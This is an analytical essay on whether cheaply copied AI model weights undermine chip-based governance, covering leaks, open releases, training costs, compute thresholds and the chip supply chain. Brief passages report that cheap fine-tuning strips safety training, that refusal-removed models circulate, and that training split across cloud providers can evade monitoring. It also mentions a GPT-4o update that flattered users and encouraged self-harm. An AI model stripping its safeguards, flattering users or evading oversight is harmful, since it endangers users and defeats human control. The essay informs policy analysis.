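# Physical limits on the spread of AI when models can be copied cheaply

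## The argument from cheap copying, and the terms it uses

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer stores the weights in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Files are easy to copy, so many people conclude that governments cannot contain AI by guarding physical things, as they do with nuclear material. Whether they are right depends on how much someone can do with a copy of the weights alone.

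Training produces a model's weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the network predict the next token (a fragment of text) in a very large collection of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process is repeated many times. Inference is running the finished model to get output. Both use compute, or computing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is called a FLOP.

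LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023, illustrates how much more work it takes to train a model than to copy it. Its largest version has 65 billion weights. According to Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), training it on 1.4 trillion tokens took 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips about 21 days. That is about a million chip-hours, or roughly 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. At two bytes per weight, the trained model is a file of about 130 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under twenty minutes.

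*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the ingredients of AI development as compute, data, algorithms, and the skilled people who produce and combine them. Copying a model file supplies none of these, even if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Such releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement in the standard open-source definition.

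### Holding a copy, using it at scale, building the next model

A copy of a model needs only storage until someone runs it, which takes chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. The high-bandwidth memory stacked beside each chip limits which models it can run and how quickly. Using a model at scale, for a great many customers or simultaneous tasks, takes thousands of chips. According to Nvidia and Amazon estimates that Sastry and colleagues cite, running models (inference) already accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing.

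Building the next model requires a new training run. For a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, that run uses tens of thousands of chips, as well as data, methods and staff.

Countries differ in which of these things they can do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws on a 2024 survey of public cloud services by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found AI-capable chips available in only 30 countries. They divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips fit for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A ministry in a Compute Desert country can still download any published model. But Gomes points out that running somebody else's model cheaply does not give a country the capacity to train one.

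Fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on an existing model, makes this distinction slightly less sharp. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples, for under 20 cents, was enough to undo a commercial model's safety training. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a narrow skill, but it does not raise an old model to the general level of a new frontier model.

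### The argument in steps

Put in full, the argument from cheap copying has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's capability is in its weights.
2. Weights copy at almost no cost, and nobody can recall a copy that has got out.
3. Whoever has a copy can use the capability.
4. The capability stays valuable.
5. Therefore physical controls, on chips, factories or data centres, fail once a single copy escapes.

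The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If all four premises are true, chip controls cannot take a particular capability away from someone who already has the file and enough hardware to run it. But chip controls are also meant to limit who trains the strongest models and who can run them in bulk. One escaped copy would defeat those aims only if it also let its holder keep up with the frontier and supplied the hardware for large-scale use. The argument assumes that a copy lets its holder keep up, and people who move from "the weights are out" to "control is over" usually rely on this assumption without stating it.

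The hidden premise has some support. A holder can train a second model on the outputs of the first, a technique called distillation, which copies behaviour without copying weights. A good enough model can also write code for the next training run. Both routes still need compute, and how much they need has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from how easy models are to copy.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

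The leak of LLaMA is an early test of the whole chain. Meta let researchers whom it approved case by case download the model's weights, whereas OpenAI kept ChatGPT's model behind a website. Soon afterwards someone posted a link to LLaMA on the message board 4chan, and the files spread by BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, from March 2023, called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because the model was still fairly closed to ordinary people but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

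In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, but that a model like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They were right that a company cannot recall a model once it is public. Stanford researchers built a chatbot on LLaMA and soon took it offline, but that did not affect the underlying weights. In October 2026, the timeline in Lambert's lecture still linked to a downloadable copy of the 65-billion-weight model, on an account that is not Meta's.

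The leak confirms the claim that nobody can recall a copy, and much of the claim that a holder can use one. It is weaker evidence about how easily weights leak, because Meta had already sent the file to outsiders. Holders could run and fine-tune LLaMA, but the leak did not make them rivals of Meta, which had the chips to train the next model in the series, Llama 2, and released it in July 2023.

### Open releases in 2026

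Developers now publish strong models, so nobody needs a leak to obtain one. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The licence requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to seek a separate agreement before deploying the model. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) expects many users to ignore the terms, and notes that almost no one complied when earlier licences asked products to display the model's name.

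Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as leaking them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Anyone with a copy can also switch off any external filter and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models whose makers have removed refusals this way.

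The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class", meaning it has about three trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up about three terabytes, which a gigabit connection can download overnight. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files had appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded that the model scored 55 in October on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of several leading closed models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

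Capability lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing in a wider class of models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
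|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case these figures understate the distance to the true frontier. Even so, two to six months is a short wait, which seems to support the hidden premise but doesn't prove it.

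Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, later fell further behind, with its lag growing from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December, an increase equal to the 29 days that had passed. A model file does not improve on its own, so its lag, measured from the date the frontier first reached its level, grows by a day every day. Open models stay close to the frontier because well-equipped developers keep training new ones, and Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. Someone who downloads each new release can therefore stay within a few months of the frontier, but only while companies with enough chips keep training models and giving them away.

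### What counts as a chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues use cheap copying as an argument *for* controlling hardware. Their paper introduced the detailed chip version of the chokepoint idea that later writers use, although they name Tim Hwang's 2018 work as a forerunner and the United States had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. They observe that one copy of a model runs on little compute and that thieves or publishers can spread copies to anyone, so no regulator will find every deployment. They conclude that rules on use cannot be enough and that governments need to intervene earlier, while dangerous models are being developed, when compute is the easiest input to see and to withhold. They accept that such controls work poorly against small deployments once the weights are available.

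Much of the disagreement is thus about timing. Chip controls seem too late to someone considering a copy that has already escaped, but still useful to someone considering who will be able to train a future model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend separate measures for these two cases. Governments would track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, while a separate information security effort would protect model weights. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect highly capable models to be openly released if governments intervene little, and they see controls on specialised chips as a way to halt development.

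"Chokepoint" is used loosely in much of this debate. A stricter definition is an input that is necessary, scarce and slow to replace, and that comes from few enough parties for someone to deny or watch access to it. The table below tests each part of this definition on an easy case, thousands of AI chips, and a hard one, the weights of a trained model. The entries for chips rely on evidence from Sastry and colleagues as of early 2024.

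| Condition | Test | AI chips in the thousands | Weights of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Can anyone get the same result without it? | No, for frontier training or for serving many users | No, for running that model; but a rival can train its own |
| Scarce | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Yes; large orders took months or years to fill | No; a copy leaves the original intact |
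| Excludable | Can the holder refuse access and make it stick? | Yes; the owner can cut the power or the network | Only until the first copy escapes |
| Detectable | Can an outsider find it and measure it? | Usually; 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw over 25 megawatts | No; it is a file on a disk |
| Concentrated | Do few parties supply it? | Yes; one company makes most of the advanced chips | One developer at first, then anyone with a copy |
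| Slow to substitute | How long does a replacement take? | Years; some of the machinery took decades to develop | Two to six months, for recent flagship open models |

Sastry and colleagues use their own four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They rate compute "high" on all four. The table lists quantifiability under detection because an inspector who finds chips can count them. Analysts can add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed.

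Their ratings for a trained model are less obvious. They are low for detectability and quantifiability, medium for excludability, and high for concentration. The last two make sense for a model that has never left its developer. One company holds all the copies and can refuse everyone else access, so the weights come close to being a chokepoint, though one that outsiders would find hard to monitor. Once the weights escape, the company can no longer deny access, because anyone who has a copy can supply others. Weights are the hard case because this change can happen within hours and without any outward sign.

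The chips' marks can also change, though more slowly. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute, weakens the claim that a given quantity of chips is necessary. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to spot than training in one large data centre, and an owner could try to hide a large data centre underground. A building full of chips needs a power supply that outsiders can notice, but a few dozen chips could sit in an ordinary server room. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy of a large model needs about that many.

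## The computing power needed to train a frontier model

To keep up with the frontier, the holder of a copied model has to train a successor or wait for someone else to publish one. Publicly available figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of training one.

### The price of one final run

An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision common in training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and a well-run job gets about 40 per cent of the peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 chips.

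*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The table applies that price to three sizes of training run.

| Size of run | Chip-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 3,200 | $10–21 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 32,000 | $100–210 million |
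| 10²⁷ FLOP | 700 million | 320,000 | $1.0–2.1 billion |

The result is sensitive to how much of the chips' peak speed the developer achieves. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 per cent for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At those rates the 10²⁶ run takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours and costs $120 million to $560 million.

Many large companies and most rich governments could pay that, but it is a lot for a small AI developer. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on all their research computing in the year for which Denain and Wu have figures. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 32,000 chips would be under 2 per cent of its stock.

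These prices apply only if someone will rent out the chips. A buyer refused by every cloud provider has to build a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give, 32,000 H100s need about 40 megawatts. A proportional share of the up-front cost is $1.5 billion, roughly ten times the rent.

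### Kaplan's statement of December 2026

Recent frontier models have mostly needed less compute than the run in this example. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of the company's internal data on training. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies slow down at agreed limits. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gave a fuller account. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He also calls compute perhaps the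 most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and reinforcement learning all use it.

Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may be exceptions that used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that training it again with newer methods would take about 10²⁶, and that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. At the rental prices above, that last run would cost $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion. These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic says that outsiders usually guess too high.

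Even so, the statement weakens one common version of the chokepoint claim. If a frontier-level final run costs a few hundred million dollars or less, many firms in many countries can pay for it, so the computing power it needs is no longer concentrated among a few firms. Preventing misuse would mean keeping a few tens of thousands of chips from everyone who might misuse them. The claim is stronger for the computing done before the final run.

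### Research compute

A developer does not know in advance which data, network design or training schedule will work, so it runs many small experiments and repeats the promising ones at larger scale. It also generates synthetic data and abandons some models. Denain and Wu estimated how much of developers' research spending goes to the final training runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from the companies' filings for their Hong Kong share listings, then worked out the cost of each released model from its training FLOP. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate covering 2024.

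Final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

If these shares held for a developer whose final run cost $100 million to $210 million, its whole research bill would be roughly $0.5 billion to $2.2 billion. This estimate is crude because each share covers a year of a company's releases, and because a follower may be able to skip some experiments by learning what works from papers, rumours and the behaviour of published models. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

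Reinforcement learning requires additional computing power. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which runs the chips further below their peak speed than ordinary training does. At 10 per cent of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 280 million chip-hours, four times the figure in the worked example. The gains in capability can be large. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text before this stage, yet according to Radar Digital they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

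A developer can use less compute for a model's final training run while using more for research. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its total development probably used more, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Spending has kept growing since. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. At that rate, the rent for a 10²⁶ FLOP run equals one or two days of Anthropic's spending, which covers serving customers as well as research. In 2025, the company spent $4.1 billion on training models, out of total expenses that Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly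 three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

Customers pay for a growing part of this computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at a reported $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. It describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which buys the compute to produce better models. Someone who has only a copied model file would need money from another source to start that loop.

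### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this model, a developer with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute progresses at about 35 per cent of the leader's rate. It would need 6.6 times as much labour to match the leader. Copies of a model can supply some of that labour by writing code and running experiments, but each working copy uses chips that the developer is already short of. The exponents are assumptions, so the numbers only illustrate the trade-off between labour and compute.

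Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the same gap through cases. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay considers three ways a poorer company could make up such a difference. One is to invent better methods faster, but richer companies can afford more experiments and higher salaries. Another is to copy other companies' methods, but the poorer company would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. The leaders would move on in that time, and they can also copy the poorer company's methods.

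Distillation is the most promising of the three. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its R1 model into a smaller one with 32 billion weights, which scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3. The gap was wider on a test of graduate-level science, where the smaller model scored 62.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 33.8 per cent on the science test. Epoch AI concludes that distillation may reduce compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their makers optimised them for, and a developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to go further.

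This is the best support for the assumption that having a copy of a model is enough to keep up. R1 itself took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's speculative guess for OpenAI's o1, the earlier model whose approach R1 followed, is 4 × 10²⁵. Open-weight models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the frontier, even though some of their makers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year while the leaders spend tens of billions. Following the leaders costs much less than leading, but it still requires a company with thousands of chips and a research staff, and distillation depends on someone else continuing to train strong teacher models.

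### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use the size of a training run to decide which models need extra oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. Kaplan's statement implies that most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below the threshold in the two state laws.

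A threshold on training compute can also miss capable models because their developers did not do all the work in one run:

- **Fine-tuning.** A company that downloads a strong model and spends 10²³ FLOP adapting it gets nearly all of the original's ability. If the law counts only the new run, the company has used a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold.
- **Distillation.** Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distil it. For a student with 32 billion weights, that is about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP of extra training, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The cost of training the teacher appears in another company's accounts, if anywhere.
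- **Extra inference.** A user can let a finished model work longer on a problem, or sample many answers and keep the best. Its results improve while its training total stays the same.

Regulators also rely on the developers' own figures. Ansari found no independent way to check them in the EU Act, the 2023 US executive order (since revoked), or Britain's voluntary system.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026. That would cover more models and more companies, since renting the computing power for such a run costs $10 million to $21 million. OpenAI's chief scientist prefers limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's objection that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a better loss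 than OpenAI's o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's index against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss could block the weaker model and allow the stronger one.

Another option is to restrict all the compute that AI companies use to make models more capable, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up progress. Such a rule targets the research budget, where the leading companies have their advantage. It would do little about a small firm that distils or fine-tunes someone else's model.

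### Training spread over many sites

Dividing the work among many data centres or many small owners does not reduce the total computation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 70 million H100-hours at the assumed speed wherever the chips are, and usually more when they are far apart, because they spend longer waiting for data from each other.

The delay comes from keeping the copies of the model synchronized. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their weight adjustments after every step, and LLaMA's largest version took about 350,000 steps. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange means sending two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours over a gigabit connection. A 90-day run has time for fewer than 500 such exchanges. Researchers have developed methods that let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing a combined update, and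 compression makes the updates smaller. A company with a few large sites can also lease much faster links. Thousands of small owners with ordinary connections and mixed hardware face a harder problem, because each needs enough memory to hold its part of the model and any of them may drop out.

Splitting the work is more useful for avoiding notice. Ten four-megawatt sites attract less attention than one forty-megawatt site. Cloud providers record chip-hours and network use for billing, but Ansari points out that nobody combines these records across providers. A customer refused by one provider can therefore divide the job among several others. Software that recognises AI training from such records reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but it is less accurate when the work runs across providers. Some runs would fall below a reporting threshold without being divided. The 2023 executive order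 required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, and 32,000 H100s have a peak of about a third of that.

Research computing is easier to spread across sites than a final training run, because experiments are mostly separate, smaller jobs. Much of reinforcement learning can also be split up, since distant sites can generate attempts and send back only the results. A hidden programme could therefore spread its work widely, but it would still need billions of dollars' worth of chip time each year to match a leading company's research.

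## Who makes AI chips, and how hard they are to replace

A developer that wants to train a successor to a copied model needs chips that few companies can make. Making chips can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). At several of those steps, one to three companies supply nearly the whole world.

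### The steps and their suppliers

Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. Most of the world's chip-design software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI chip production needs fewer than 20 factories.

The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to project the pattern onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. A factory without them can use older machines and expose each layer several times, but this is slower, costs more and risks more defects.

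SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging then joins the memory to the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC dominates this step too, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative at comparable scale. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the finished chips into servers.

The shares in the table come from Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column relies mainly on Epoch AI's 2026 study of the chip roadmap of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. China is a well-funded newcomer that cannot legally buy the best foreign tools. A country that could buy them might need less time, and a country poorer than China would need more.

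| Step | Main suppliers | Share | China's progress towards replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | 86% of AI chips | Three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 92% of the most advanced logic comes from Taiwan | About half of TSMC's transistor density until at least 2030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | No machines of its own until after 2030 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% | Two generations behind; output growing quickly to 2030 |
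| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | Experienced firms; stacked AI chips planned for 2030 |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Several large firms | Already ships large systems |
| Power | Local utilities and generators | No dominant supplier | Already has ample supply |

Akimitsu compares how concentrated the steps are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results. A single supplier gives 10,000 and four equal suppliers give 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, while cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. Akimitsu points out that each of these inputs is a small part of the finished product's cost, so a higher price does little harm, but losing the supply stops production.

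### Which step is the tightest

EUV machines come closest to meeting every condition for a chokepoint. One company makes them, its government can refuse export licences, and each machine is about the size of a bus. But they aren't strictly necessary, because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes usable AI chips without them. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC also wastes more silicon on defective chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that under half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

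Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because HBM is expensive and scarce. But HBM is easier to hoard than lithography machines. Chinese buyers stockpiled about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before US export controls on memory took effect.

Advanced packaging is highly concentrated but easier for China to replace. The Chinese firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for decades, and China can still import many of the tools for bonding dies. Nvidia's share of chip design reflects customers' preferences as well as necessity, since AMD, Google and Huawei all design working alternatives.

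Servers and electricity are too widely available to be chokepoints for China. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips. Each has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that using five times as many chips more than makes up for this. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's expansion of electricity generation as a possible way to narrow the gap in AI.

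Memory is therefore Huawei's tightest constraint now. Epoch AI assumes that it will remain so through 2028, although by then more of the gap with Nvidia will come from the weaker performance of each chip, which SMIC's older process holds back. A shipment of memory runs out, but a chipmaking machine can help make chips for years, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips.

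### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300. Converting each company's mix of chips to H100-equivalents gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so the computing power of Huawei's output would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

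Epoch AI worked out Huawei's figure from the memory available to the company. About 750,000 of the chips use slower memory instead of HBM, and 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in during 2025. Another 80,000 use HBM smuggled more recently, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China.

A second calculation counts only Chinese HBM, to show what Huawei could keep producing without foreign supplies. It starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei gets 75 per cent of this output in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, added output from a smaller Chinese supplier, and subtracted defective memory. It then estimated Nvidia's HBM supply from Nvidia's share of world production. Multiplying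 the gap in memory by the gap in compute per gigabyte gives the gap in total compute.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | Nearly 200× | About 100× |

The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its size, but the compute gap only halves, because Nvidia's newer chips do much more computation per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in peak speed, measured between the best chips, to grow from about 7-fold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027.

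The 2026 figures are sensitive to timing. Epoch AI treats the wafer numbers as rates reached only at the end of each year, and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut Huawei's estimated 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The total gap is 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, which often limits inference more than calculating speed does.

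In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire reached similar results. He calculated that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, it would produce only 2 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. Both studies use the companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measurements would be. Huawei announced a faster roadmap in September 2026. Somala and Bye took it into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

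Huawei plans to get around the lithography limit by stacking layers of logic. It is starting with phone chips and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Large chips are harder to stack because each die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's illustration, a defect density that leaves 70 per cent of phone-sized dies working leaves only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7) but only about 1 per cent of the large ones (0.12 × 0.12). Nvidia expects to stack more advanced dies in 2028.

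Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but at least half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides evidence about the chips actually in use. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity from satellite images. They identified the cooling equipment on each building and calculated how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. They left out one zone because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. To judge which buildings were running, they relied partly on water vapour above the cooling towers and the blur of moving fans.

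Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips Horinger contains from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre, in Tennessee, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has about 7 per cent as much computing capacity, or roughly 3 to 13 per cent when only the uncertainty about Horinger is included.

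According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, compared with 946 at Colossus 2. It gets about 40 per cent as much computing capacity from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does. Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 123,000 H100s, or 11 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

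The Horinger site is weaker evidence of China's ability to manufacture AI chips than its owner's name suggests. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. The Ascend 950 depends much more on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and Epoch AI expects the first Horinger building with those chips to open in early 2028.

Even 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity is enough for a large training run. Huawei has reported a run on roughly 6,000 of its chips that used about 30 per cent of their peak speed (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). At that rate, the whole Horinger site could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks without interruption. Breakdowns would lengthen this, and the research before a final run would need far more computing time.

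### Training models on Chinese chips

Some Chinese developers have redesigned their models to get more from weaker chips. Meituan, a delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Training it on 35 trillion tokens therefore took an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP, about one thirty-third of what it would have taken if every token used every weight. Meituan also stored common token patterns in a large lookup table, which replaces some calculation with memory, and connected the chips in groups to reduce delays.

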